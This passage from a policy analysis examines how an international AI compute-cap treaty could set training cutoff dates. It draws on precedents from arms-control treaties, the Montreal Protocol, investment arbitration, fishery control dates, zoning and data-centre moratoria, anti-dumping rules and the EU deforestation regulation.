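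Unless the treaty provides otherwise, a state can end provisional application by notifying the others that it does not intend to join, and it can still join once its developers have finished training. An entry-into-force cutoff would let those developers keep their models. Provisional application therefore works best alongside an earlier cutoff, which would leave them nothing to gain from the state's withdrawal. National law is another obstacle, since an American president, for example, would probably need an act of Congress before ordering companies to stop training.

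By February 2026, 118 states had ratified the Vienna Convention, according to the encyclopedia article *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*. The United States has not ratified it, but recognises parts of it as a restatement of existing law. China joined in 1997, with a reservation to the article under which some disputes go to the International Court of Justice. The two countries could disagree about which of these rules bind the United States. They can avoid this disagreement by writing the cutoff, and any provisional application, into the AI treaty itself.

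### Dates that earlier treaties chose

Negotiators have used this freedom in several ways. Each treaty below contains a date earlier than its own entry into force.

| Treaty | Cutoff | Signature | Entry into force | Time from cutoff to entry into force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (aircraft carriers) | 12 November 1921 | 6 February 1922 | 17 August 1923 | 21 months |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1 January 1967 | 1 July 1968 | 5 March 1970 | 38 months |
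| SALT I Interim Agreement | 1 July 1972 | 26 May 1972 | 3 October 1972 | 3 months |
| Threshold Test Ban Treaty | 31 March 1976 | 3 July 1974 | 11 December 1990 | Over 14 years |
| Montreal Protocol | 16 September 1987 | 16 September 1987 | 1 January 1989 | 15 months |

The Non-Proliferation Treaty treats a country as a nuclear-weapon state only if it had "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device "prior to 1 January 1967". The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China qualified, and every other member had to promise never to acquire nuclear weapons. The cutoff fell 18 months before the treaty opened for signature, so no government could qualify by rushing a test after reading the final text. An explosion is also easy to date, unlike the training of a model, which leaves no such public signal. A country that had secretly built a bomb without testing it did not qualify,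 which avoided arguments about when a weapon was complete.

The 38-month gap is close to the 43 months between announcement and entry into force in the invented timetable, and longer than any of the gaps in the tax examples. But the date excluded no country that had already tested a bomb, because no sixth country tested one until India did in May 1974. An AI cutoff equally far back would affect developers that had trained models in the meantime, and their governments would resist it more.

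The Montreal Protocol has something closer to a binding-contract rule. It set each country's production limits relative to its 1986 production. A country could add to that baseline the output of factories "under construction, or contracted for, prior to 16 September 1987", the day of signature. National legislation also had to have provided for the factories before 1 January 1987, the country had to finish them by the end of 1990, and the extra production could not raise the country's yearly consumption above half a kilogram per person. The rule suited the Soviet Union, which had planned new factories in its five-year plan.

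The earlier of the two dates in 1987 closed a loophole. A government that followed the talks that summer could still sign contracts before September, but it was too late to pass a law by the end of 1986. A compute treaty could similarly require two pieces of evidence, such as a contract signed before the treaty was and a training plan that the developer had filed with a regulator before the announcement. The protocol's later cuts also covered the new factories, because they applied to the enlarged baseline.

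In the SALT I Interim Agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union froze parts of their missile forces for five years. They agreed not to start building more fixed launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles "after July 1, 1972", five weeks after they signed. The limit on submarine missile launchers was based on the number "operational and under construction on the date of signature". The two countries therefore had to agree on how many were under construction, and a protocol set the Soviet baseline at 740. A treaty that exempted training runs already in progress would need a similar count of those runs.

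The two delegations also recorded an understanding that, until the agreements entered into force, neither side would do anything they would prohibit once binding, unless one side gave notice that it would not ratify. Such a promise not to change the situation during ratification is called a standstill. It served the purpose of Article 18 better than the article itself does, because both sides knew exactly which acts to avoid.

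The Threshold Test Ban Treaty had by far the longest wait for ratification. In July 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to ban underground nuclear weapon tests above 150 kilotons from March 31, 1976, but they did not ratify the treaty until 1990. In 1976 both said they would observe the limit in the meantime. But the treaty's exchange of data about test sites, which each side needed to estimate the other's yields, had to wait for ratification. American officials spent much of the 1980s accusing the Soviet Union of probable violations that they could not prove. An AI cutoff that took effect years before its inspections could lead to a similar dispute.

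The delayed start also gave both countries almost 21 months to finish larger tests. American laboratories were still exploding devices of more than 200 kilotons in mid-March 1976, although they might have carried out some of those tests anyway. A compute cap that began long after signature would invite a similar rush to train larger models, which developers would then keep.

### The battleship *Mutsu*

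The Washington Naval Conference came closest to the announcement-date cutoff that an AI cap might use. Delegates expected only formalities on the opening day, 12 November 1921, but the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, "sprang a surprise", in the words of a newspaper cable (Papers Past's *Disarmament*). He proposed that the United States, Britain and Japan scrap 66 ships, speaking before some 400 journalists and the entire US Congress, according to Dickinson College's *Washington Naval Conference* (2020).

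*Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Harding and Hughes, 1921) proposed that the three countries build no new battleships or battle cruisers for at least ten years. The United States would scrap 15 that it was building, on which it had already spent more than $330 million. For smaller warships, submarines and aircraft carriers, Hughes proposed that navies could finish any whose keels they had laid by 11 November 1921, the day before his speech. Ships started in response to the speech would therefore not qualify.

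For capital ships, Hughes used a list of names. Japan would keep its new battleship *Nagato* but scrap her sister ship *Mutsu*, which the American plan described as "launched", meaning afloat but unfinished. Japanese newspapers replied that the navy had already commissioned her, according to another cable in Papers Past. If so, she was in the same position as the new battleship that Hughes wanted the United States to keep. The navy commissioned her on 24 October, less than three weeks before the speech. Public collections had paid for part of the ship, and people in Japan felt strongly about the issue.

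By 30 November the talks had stalled. Navy General Board, a naval-history site, describes Japan's demand to keep *Mutsu* as non-negotiable. But a cable of 14 December in Papers Past reports that Japan had accepted the proposed ratio of fleets unconditionally and only pleaded for the ship. Hughes spent three days negotiating with Arthur Balfour of Britain and Admiral Kato Tomosaburo of Japan. He told them that if Japan kept *Mutsu*, the United States and Britain would have to build too.

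Hughes asked to keep two American ships that were already under construction. Balfour objected that Britain had nothing comparable, because its best ship, *Hood*, dated from before the Battle of Jutland in 1916 and later changes had only partly modernised it. He asked to build two of the huge ships Britain had recently ordered. Hughes agreed to two new ships but limited them to 35,000 tons each. The table shows the final exchange.

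| Country | Capital ships gained | Older ships given up in return |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | *Mutsu* | *Settsu* |
| United States | *Colorado* and *West Virginia* | *North Dakota* and *Delaware* |
| Britain | Two ships not yet begun | *Thunderer*, *King George V*, *Ajax* and *Centurion* |

The dispute over whether one ship was finished therefore led to five modern battleships that Hughes had not planned to allow. According to Papers Past's *Smaller Navies*, Sir John Salmond, the New Zealand delegate, was pleased and pointed out that Britain would otherwise have had no right to build its two new ships.

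The same could happen if a government insisted that its developer's nearly finished model was complete on the cutoff date. Other governments might demand above-cap models of their own in return, including ones nobody had started to train. Drafters could prevent some of this by exempting only the copy saved on the cutoff date, however incomplete. A developer in the middle of a run could keep that copy but not train it further. One way of comparing the fleets in 1921 similarly counted a half-built ship as half a ship, according to a cable in Papers Past.

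Governments expected the conference, even though Hughes's terms surprised them. Navy General Board writes that Britain had formally ordered four giant ships a few weeks earlier purely to have something to bargain with, and that its Treasury never intended to pay for them. Britain then received credit for scrapping them. A government that expected talks on AI could likewise announce enormous training clusters that it planned to trade away. This would be a less expensive form of the brinkmanship that Beccherle and Tirole describe, because the government would not have to build anything.

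Surprise can also weaken a state's commitment to what it agrees to. In the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum by the Secretary of State*, the Japanese ambassador explains that his country's delegates had meant only to express general agreement and had not committed to a ratio for smaller warships. He said they had so little time after Hughes's "bombshell" that they could not have taken any other position.

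The treaty text in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922) sets different cutoffs for aircraft carriers, Pacific bases and capital ships. Carriers "in existence or building on November 12, 1921", the day of Hughes's speech, counted as experimental, so navies could replace them at any age within their total tonnage limits. The three countries froze their Pacific bases and fortifications as they stood "at the time of the signing". For capital ships, the treaty kept the list of names, so nobody could argue about whether a ship qualified once everyone had signed. If only a few dozen models exceed an AI cap, negotiators could list them by name too, though countries could bargain over each one before signing, as they did over *Mutsu*.

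### A company that reorganised after an announcement

Companies can still sue over a cutoff that governments have agreed on. Many countries have investment treaties that let a foreign investor take the host government to arbitration. A developer might therefore look for a foreign owner after the announcement to challenge the cutoff under one of these treaties. The tobacco company Philip Morris tried something similar in Australia.

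On 29 April 2010 the Australian government announced that it would require plain packaging for cigarettes. That September, Philip Morris decided to transfer its Australian business to a company in Hong Kong, which had an investment treaty with Australia, and completed the transfer in February 2011. Parliament passed the law on 21 November 2011. The Hong Kong company began arbitration the same day (Williams 2016, *Philip Morris v Australia award released*).

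The arbitrators refused to hear the claim. In the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Award on Jurisdiction and Admissibility* (2015), they held that a company abuses its rights if it reorganises to gain treaty protection when it can already foresee a specific dispute. They considered a dispute foreseeable once there is "a reasonable prospect" that the government will adopt the measure. Here that prospect existed from the day of the announcement. The law took another 19 months, and Australia changed its prime minister and then had a minority government, but the prospect remained because the government never withdrew the plan.

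But the arbitrators dated the alleged breach of the treaty from the day parliament passed the act, not from the announcement. The Hong Kong company had acquired the business before that day, so it met this test. It lost because it had reorganised mainly, if not solely, to bring the claim, and could not prove the tax and business reasons it gave. The arbitrators accepted that companies may reorganise to protect themselves against general future risks.

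A developer that moved its model to a foreign subsidiary after the announcement of a compute cap would probably lose for the same reason. Its best reply would be that a treaty needing forty ratifications is much less certain than an Australian bill. An adopted text would probably create a reasonable prospect of a ban, but a short statement by two governments might not. The ruling would not help a government against a developer that had foreign owners long before the announcement. Arbitrators would have to hear that claim, and the early warning would matter only in deciding what the owners could reasonably have expected, as it does in national courts.

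The parties to a compute treaty could use its text to block many claims brought under earlier investment treaties. Under Article 30 of the Vienna Convention, when two states have signed successive treaties on the same subject, the later one prevails where they conflict. Arbitrators might doubt that an investment treaty and an AI treaty are about the same subject, so the drafters should state that the cutoff takes priority over investment treaties.

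### What the parties' consent settles

Between governments, consent largely settles the question. A state that ratifies a treaty with an early cutoff cannot later object that the date came before the treaty. Under Article 27 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, it also cannot use its own law to justify breaking the treaty. If its constitutional court struck down the early date, as Belgian judges did with a tax, the government would break the treaty by obeying its court. It would be safer for a government to settle whether its own law allows the early date before ratifying.

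A state might also try to consent to everything except the date. Article 19 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a state attach a reservation, a statement that changes how a treaty applies to it, unless the treaty prohibits reservations or the reservation would be incompatible with the treaty's purpose. Under most treaties, a state that does not object to a reservation within twelve months is treated as having accepted it. A government could ratify the cap but reserve a later cutoff for its own developers, and other states would have to argue about whether that defeats the treaty's purpose. A one-line ban on reservations in the treaty would avoid this problem.

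### States that join later

Under Article 24 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty enters into force for a late joiner on the day it consents, unless the text provides otherwise. If a compute treaty tied its cutoff to entry into force "for each party", a country that joined in 2034 would get a 2034 cutoff. The Non-Proliferation Treaty avoids this by using one date for everybody, 1 January 1967. South Africa dismantled its six nuclear weapons and joined in 1991 as a non-nuclear-weapon state. India, which first tested a bomb in 1974, could not join as a nuclear-weapon state and has stayed out, as have Pakistan and Israel. A common cutoff removes the reward for acting after it, but a country that has already done so has little reason to join.

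GATT let its members keep some older laws that conflicted with its rules. For founding members, the laws had to exist on 30 October 1947, while later members generally used the date of their own accession agreement. This made joining easier, but a government could pass a new protectionist law while negotiating its entry and then keep it.

Separate dates would be riskier for AI. Suppose a developer moved its training to a country outside the treaty and finished a model at ten times the cap just before that country joined. On the central estimate of algorithmic progress, the model would stay ahead of models trained within the cap for about 15 months. It would probably be better than the founding members' exempt models too, since those would be years old by then. Governments that had joined promptly would see the latecomer rewarded for waiting.

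Separate cutoff dates would also give states a reason to withdraw and rejoin. Finke recommends letting states withdraw from an AI agreement with four months' notice, which is shorter than in most of the treaties he cites for comparison. If rejoining reset the cutoff, a state could withdraw, let its developers train an above-cap model, and rejoin with the model exempt.

### States that stay out

Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not agreed to them, so it would not restrict what a developer in a country outside the treaty trained before or after the cutoff.

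The Washington powers could not limit other countries' fleets, but they did restrict their own role in supplying them. Any warship that a member's shipyards built for an outsider had to stay within the treaty's size and gun limits, and members could not sell or give their own warships to foreign navies. A compute treaty could similarly stop members' data centres from training above-cap models for outsiders, and stop the owners of exempt models from sending the weights abroad. The Montreal Protocol went further by restricting trade in the controlled chemicals with countries outside it, and every member of the United Nations eventually joined.

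Scher and colleagues expect that a coalition led by the United States and China could attract nearly all other states with security guarantees and access to AI infrastructure, and pressure the rest with sanctions and chip export controls. They estimate that without global enforcement, the next closest country would catch up with the two leaders in a couple of years. Finke thinks members might then have grounds to leave the agreement.

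If an early cutoff got American and Chinese developers to stop training above-cap models at the announcement in March 2027, an outsider could catch up around the spring of 2029, a year and a half before the treaty enters into force in the invented timetable. Controls on selling chips to outsiders would therefore also have to begin at the announcement.

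## How do other regulators fix a date while a rule is still being debated?

A finance minister can announce a tax without warning, but governments seldom negotiate a treaty in secret. Fishery councils, town governments, trade ministries and the European Union also make rules in public, often over several years, and each has a way to fix a date before the rule is final. The model clauses below, which are invented like the earlier timetable, adapt those methods to a compute cap.

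### Control dates in American fisheries

When US officials limit a crowded fishery, they often give permits or quotas to people who already fish there, which encourages people to catch more before the limit starts. The Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Control date* describes how people often rush to enter a fishery once officials start work on a new plan for it. To discourage this, a council can announce a control date, which warns that fishing after that day may not count towards a permit or quota.

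In 2003 the fishery council for the Pacific coast was considering individual quotas for boats that trawl for whiting and other groundfish. It wanted to base the quotas on past catches, so boats could have earned larger ones by fishing harder while the council worked out the details. The National Marine Fisheries Service therefore set a control date of 6 November 2003 in a notice issued nine weeks later, on 9 January 2004 (*Fisheries Off West Coast States and in the Western Pacific*). Boats with permits could keep fishing and selling their catch, but fish landed after the control date might not count towards their quotas. The agency did not guarantee anyone a future in the fishery, however early they had started.

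The notice gave few details of the quotas, which took the council more than five years to design. A control date needs less detail than a US Treasury notice on a coming tax regulation because it commits the regulator to less. In a similar notice for black sea bass, the National Marine Fisheries Service (2001) said it might choose a different date or drop the plan, and told fishers to preserve records of their participation.

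The agency did honour the whiting date, although it took a long time and two lawsuits. The final rule of October 2010 counted boats' catches only up to 2003. In *Pacific Dawn v. Pritzker*, Judge Ikuta (2016) set out the agency's two reasons for keeping the date. If councils often abandoned control dates, fishers would treat each new one as a signal to fish harder. Abandoning this one would also have rewarded people who fished speculatively, at the expense of those who heeded the warning.

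Companies that had fished much more in later years sued. In 2011 a district judge found that the agency had not explained why it used 2003 for boats but 2004 for processing plants. The council reconsidered, heard more than seven hours of public testimony and kept both dates. The agency explained that processors could not have known until 2005 that the control date might apply to them, and that a plant on land cannot easily move between fisheries to build a catch history. The appeals court accepted this explanation in 2016.

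The companies also objected that the old date gave quotas to 34 permit holders who no longer fished for whiting, almost a fifth of the total. The agency replied that most of them had been active elsewhere or held the permits as an investment, and that only 1.5 percent of the permits were truly inactive. An early AI cutoff could also exempt models their owners no longer used, but this would matter less because an unused model doesn't take computation away from anyone else.

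The quotas began in January 2011, more than seven years after the control date and about twice the wait in the invented timetable. The precedent is weaker than that length suggests, because fishery law required the agency to weigh several factors and the court asked only whether it had done so reasonably. Judges might examine a ban on running a model more strictly.

A squid fishery on the Atlantic coast shows how a control date can fail. The National Marine Fisheries Service announced a control date of 2 August 2013 for *Illex* squid to discourage speculative investment. In June 2017 the regional council considered new permit rules but did not adopt them. Fishing effort and landings then rose substantially, and boats used up the quota early in each year from 2017 to 2019, according to the Mid-Atlantic Fishery Management Council (2022).

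Annual application packages highlighted the date from 2014 to 2019, so permit holders could hardly have missed it. But by 2020 the Mid-Atlantic Fishery Management Council was considering options that counted later catches. Under one option in its *Briefing Book* (2020), 35 of the 75 permits would have qualified for the top tier on catches up to 2013, and another 15 would have received lower tiers, with limits on each trip, for catches up to 2018. NOAA Fisheries rejected the permit changes altogether in September 2022, according to its *Amendment 22 to the Mackerel, Squid, and Butterfish Fishery Management Plan Decision* (2022), so people who had ignored the warning still had their permits nine years later. The higher landings do not prove that fishers had stopped believing the date would count, because squid numbers vary greatly from year to year.

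For a compute cap, the governments sponsoring the talks could publish a similar notice on the first day:

> A future treaty may deny an exemption to any AI model whose training ends after 1 March 2027. Earlier models have no guarantee of an exemption. Developers must preserve their records of large training runs from today.

Governments could issue a record-keeping requirement before they agreed on a cap. The records would need to include the start and end dates of each large training run, its total computation and a way to identify the finished model. Because the cap might later fall, developers would have to keep records for runs well below the expected cap, perhaps from 10^24 FLOP upwards. They could continue training in the meantime.

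The word "may" weakens the warning. In the earlier example, the developer hurries if it thinks the chance of an exemption is above 43 percent, and governments that had handled a previous date as the squid council did would struggle to persuade it that the chance was lower. The sponsors could make the warning firmer by committing to the date and leaving only the size of the cap open.

Control dates can also cover the assets that companies would use to act early. The Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Description of control dates for PFMC fisheries* (2024) lists a control date of 13 June 2017, which served to warn companies that they might not be able to keep any additional catcher-processor permits they accumulated. Governments could likewise warn developers that a treaty might not let them keep very large chip clusters built after a certain date.

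### Zoning changes that have not passed yet

A landowner who hears that a town plans to ban warehouses might apply for a warehouse permit before the ban passes. In some US states, the pending-ordinance doctrine lets the town refuse a permit that conflicts with a pending ordinance (local law). In Pennsylvania, a change is generally pending once the municipality has resolved to consider a particular plan and has advertised a public hearing, so the municipality sets the cutoff date. The landowner can still apply for anything that both the old and new rules allow.

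A Pennsylvania township advertised a zoning change on 1 December 2019 and held a hearing on it on 14 January 2020. The Legal Intelligencer reports that the developer Jaindl applied to build a warehouse on the day of the hearing. The township adopted the change two weeks later and refused the application. The local zoning board and a trial court sided with the township, but an appeals court disagreed. According to Mondaq's *Zoning vs Land Development*, it held that the doctrine the township relied on, which allows a pending zoning change to block new applications, covers simple permit applications but not "land development", a category in state law that includes projects of this kind. The doctrine therefore did not stop a large project, and large projects are where a compute treaty would most need such a rule.

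Other states give more weight to the application. *Protections Against Changes in Zoning* explains that Washington State officials must judge a complete building application under the rules in force when the owner filed it. Utah has a similar rule but makes an exception for pending ordinances, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Advisory Opinion 238*. The exception generally lapses if the local government has not passed the change within 180 days. A Florida Senate analysis notes that in parts of the state, an owner who knew of an imminent zoning change cannot claim to have relied on the old rules in good faith.

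Washington's approach would be risky for AI because filling in a form costs far less than training a model. A developer could apply for dozens of above-cap runs the day before the rules changed and decide later which ones to do.

### How moratoria treated data centres already in the queue

Local governments have recently had to decide what to do with pending applications for AI data centres. St. Charles, Missouri, avoided that decision in August 2025 because the developer of a contested project withdrew its application just before the city adopted a one-year moratorium. A year later, most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause new data centres, according to *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026).

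Palm Beach County, Florida, blocked new data center applications before it had passed a moratorium on them. On 7 July 2026, commissioners told staff to draft the moratorium and stopped accepting applications the same day by declaring "zoning in progress" (The Real Deal, *Palm Beach County pumps breaks on data center proposals*, 2026). This Florida doctrine lets a local government suspend proposals while it considers new rules. Developers therefore could not file during the 11 weeks before the final vote on 24 September (Dorsainvil, *Palm Beach County commissioners unanimously approve moratorium on new hyperscale AI data*, 2026).

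The moratorium in Palm Beach County's *ULDC Revisions Staff Report* (2026) would last up to a year and would also cover pending applications, unless the county had already deemed them sufficient. It applies to data centres with an expected peak demand of at least 50 megawatts. According to *Palm Beach County commissioners put a halt on massive artificial intelligence data* (Brutus, 2026), the county adds up demand across a whole site so that developers cannot avoid the moratorium by splitting a project.

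One large proposal, the 600-megawatt Project Tango, was exempt from the freeze because its developers had filed earlier. Commissioners rejected it anyway the following week, as WLRN's *'Not compatible'* (2026) reports. Filing early protected the developers from the new rule but did not entitle them to approval under the old one. Similarly, a compute treaty could still require a model finished before the cutoff to pass any safety tests that applied to other models.

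New York gave developers more warning. The state legislature passed a one-year moratorium bill on 4 June 2026, and the governor signed an executive order imposing a moratorium on 14 July, according to Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026). The order took effect on signing. According to DLA Piper (2026), it exempts applications that the state's environmental department had already determined to be complete and puts other pending ones on hold. Developers had almost six weeks after the legislature's vote to file, but the department also had to find their applications complete before the order was signed.

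Maine's moratorium bill would have stopped permits for data centres of 20 megawatts or more until November 2027. Governor Janet Mills vetoed it in April 2026 because it did not exempt a $550 million project at a former paper mill in Jay, which was under contract and had several permits. She wrote in her veto letter that she would have signed the bill with that exemption (Office of the Governor of Maine, 2026). The legislature sustained the veto, as her office reported in *Governor Mills Signs Executive Order to Establish Maine Data Center Advisory Council*. A treaty that needed a particular country's ratification could fail the same way over one model. Japan used similar leverage in 1921 to save the battleship *Mutsu*.

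Anne Arundel County in Maryland passed a 15-month data centre moratorium in September 2026 but exempted expansions of existing data centres (Gellman 2026, *Anne Arundel County opts for 15-month data center moratorium over outright ban*). An equivalent exemption in a compute treaty would allow unlimited further training of old models, which Scher and colleagues' draft forbids.

The zoning rules suggest a clause that stops the training itself while governments finish the treaty:

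> From the day governments publish a draft cap, national regulators may not approve a training run above it unless they had already found the application complete. This restriction ends after twelve months if governments have not adopted a treaty.

Suppose the governments in the invented timetable publish a draft when talks open on 1 September 2027 and adopt the treaty nine months later. Because they adopt it, the restriction stays in place, and Models C to G are never built unless a regulator had found their applications complete by that September. Under a control date, developers could have built those models, but might have had to withdraw them later.

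But towns already issue building permits, while AI developers generally don't need a permit to train a model. Governments would first have to pass licensing laws, perhaps before talks began. Regulators would then need to know the planned computation, chips, sites and dates for each training run before it started. They would also have to add up the computation from runs that build on the same model, as Palm Beach adds up demand on the same site. If the treaty failed, developers in participating countries would have lost up to a year to competitors elsewhere.

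### Duties that reach back only after a surge

Anti-dumping duties are extra tariffs on goods that foreign companies sell abroad too cheaply, usually for less than they charge at home. An investigation takes months, so importers can stock up before the duties start. To address this, the US rule in the eCFR's *§ 351.206 Critical circumstances* lets the Commerce Department apply duties up to 90 days earlier than usual if "critical circumstances" exist.

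The domestic company that asked for the investigation normally makes the allegation, and the department decides. It compares imports over at least three months from the start of the case with imports over an equally long period just before. It also considers seasonal trends and the imports' share of the market. It generally calls imports massive only if they rose by at least 15 percent. Importers can keep buying throughout, but they risk owing duty on goods they have already sold.

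The rule also covers importers who expect a case before it begins. Suppose they normally bring in 100,000 tonnes of steel a quarter, raise this to 130,000 when rumours start, and bring in 140,000 after the case begins. The usual comparison, between imports just before and just after the case begins, shows a rise of less than 8 percent. If the department finds that the rumours gave importers reason to expect the case, it can compare imports before and after the rumours started instead, which shows a rise of 30 percent.

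World trade law permits this but sets further conditions. Article 10.6 of the WTO's Anti-Dumping Agreement allows duties on goods that entered up to 90 days before provisional measures took effect. Either the product must have a history of harmful dumping, or it must be the case that the importer knew or should have known that the exporter was dumping and would cause harm. Massive imports in a short time must also be likely to seriously undermine the duty, and importers must have a chance to comment. Under Article 10.8, the duties cannot apply to goods that entered before the investigation began.

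The rule is attractive because importers who do not rush lose nothing, but it is slow. The Commerce Department has said that it often gets shipment data too late, which makes it "virtually impossible" to reach a finding before its preliminary decision on dumping if it uses the normal comparison periods. A US anti-dumping case normally takes more than five months to reach that decision, so goods that arrive in the first weeks can escape the duties even with the extra 90 days. The US International Trade Commission must also find that the imports would seriously undermine the duties, and it seldom does.

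Copying the rule would work badly for AI. In the invented timetable, 90 days before entry into force is 3 July 2030, so the earlier date could catch Model F, finished that July, but not Models B to E. The 15 percent test would also be too sensitive. An industry that doubles its training computation every year grows by about 19 percent each quarter even if no developer is rushing to beat the rule, and a single large run could push the total far higher.

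If regulators tested the industry as a whole, developers would also have reason to gamble on each other's restraint. Suppose ten developers do equal amounts of above-cap training and one of them doubles its share. The total rises by 10 percent, so the developer keeps its extra models. If two developers do this, the total rises by 20 percent and all ten face the earlier date. A fairer clause would test each developer against its own record:

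> The cutoff is the day this treaty enters into force. If a developer's above-cap training after talks opened exceeds its earlier trend by more than half, that developer's cutoff is instead the day talks opened.

The margin of one half is arbitrary, and governments would have to choose one from real data. Regulators would need at least a year of each developer's computing records from before the talks, broken down by training run, and the same records afterwards. The regular published breakdowns that Dean and Larsen propose could supply these records. Regulators should measure the trend from past records rather than a developer's stated plans. Otherwise, developers would announce enormous plans before the talks, much as Britain ordered battleships in 1921 to have something to give up.

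Even then, the clause would be hard to apply to a developer that trains one above-cap model a year, because a rushed model would look like an ordinary new one. A new company would have no trend to compare against. A developer on a steady schedule would keep every model it finished before the treaty took effect, since the clause removes only the reward for speeding up.

### The EU's deforestation date

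The EU Deforestation Regulation covers cattle, cocoa, coffee, palm oil, rubber, soya and wood, and many goods made from them. It bans their sale in the EU if they come from land where forest was cleared after 31 December 2020. The European Commission proposed the regulation on 17 November 2021, and the EU adopted it on 31 May 2023. A farmer who cleared forest in March 2021 did so before the Commission proposed the law, but still cannot sell soya from that land in the EU once the law applies.

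The Commission justified the date partly by pointing to international commitments to halt deforestation by 2020, including one of the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals. In negotiations, the European Parliament wanted the end of 2019 and the member states wanted the end of 2021, but they settled on the Commission's date. Even the member states' date was only six weeks after the proposal, so landowners would have had little time to clear forest in response.

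The duties in the EU's deforestation regulation were originally due to apply to larger companies on 30 December 2024. The EU has postponed them twice, most recently in December 2025, to 30 December 2026, but each time it kept the 2020 cutoff for clearing land. A farmer who cleared land during the delay got more time to sell products from it in the EU, but the land did not become permanently eligible. By contrast, when the EU postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties, it also moved the cutoff.

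The regulation does not make clearing illegal, and the farmer can still sell the soya in countries without such a rule. A large exporter can send soya from older farmland to Europe and the rest elsewhere. The date may therefore change where products go more than how much forest survives. A developer could similarly respond to a compute cap by running its above-cap model from a country outside the treaty.

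A cutoff date in the past can also be moved later under pressure. Soya traders in Brazil agreed in July 2006 not to buy soya from newly cleared land in the Amazon. In 2012 a new Brazilian forest law relaxed restoration duties for land that owners had cleared illegally before 22 July 2008. The traders later moved their cutoff to July 2008 to match, which made two more years of clearing acceptable. Developers that had trained above-cap models after an announced cutoff would lobby for a similar change.

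A treaty could at least rule out an accidental change:

> A developer may keep an above-cap model only if its training ended by 1 March 2027. Postponing any other duty in this treaty does not change that date.

The second sentence of the European example is the useful part because it would let governments delay the ban without exempting models finished during the delay. Developers could run those models for longer, and might therefore lobby for repeated postponements, but they would eventually have to give the models up.

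The EU could choose a cutoff date 11 months before its own proposal because satellites had already photographed the land. Companies must give the coordinates of the plots where their products grew, and officials can compare those plots with images from 2020. No one has a similar public archive of training runs. To apply the AI clause, inspectors would need a copy or digital fingerprint of each model from the cutoff date, and computing records that the developer could not have rewritten later. A control-date notice could require developers to start keeping that evidence, but only from the day governments published the notice.
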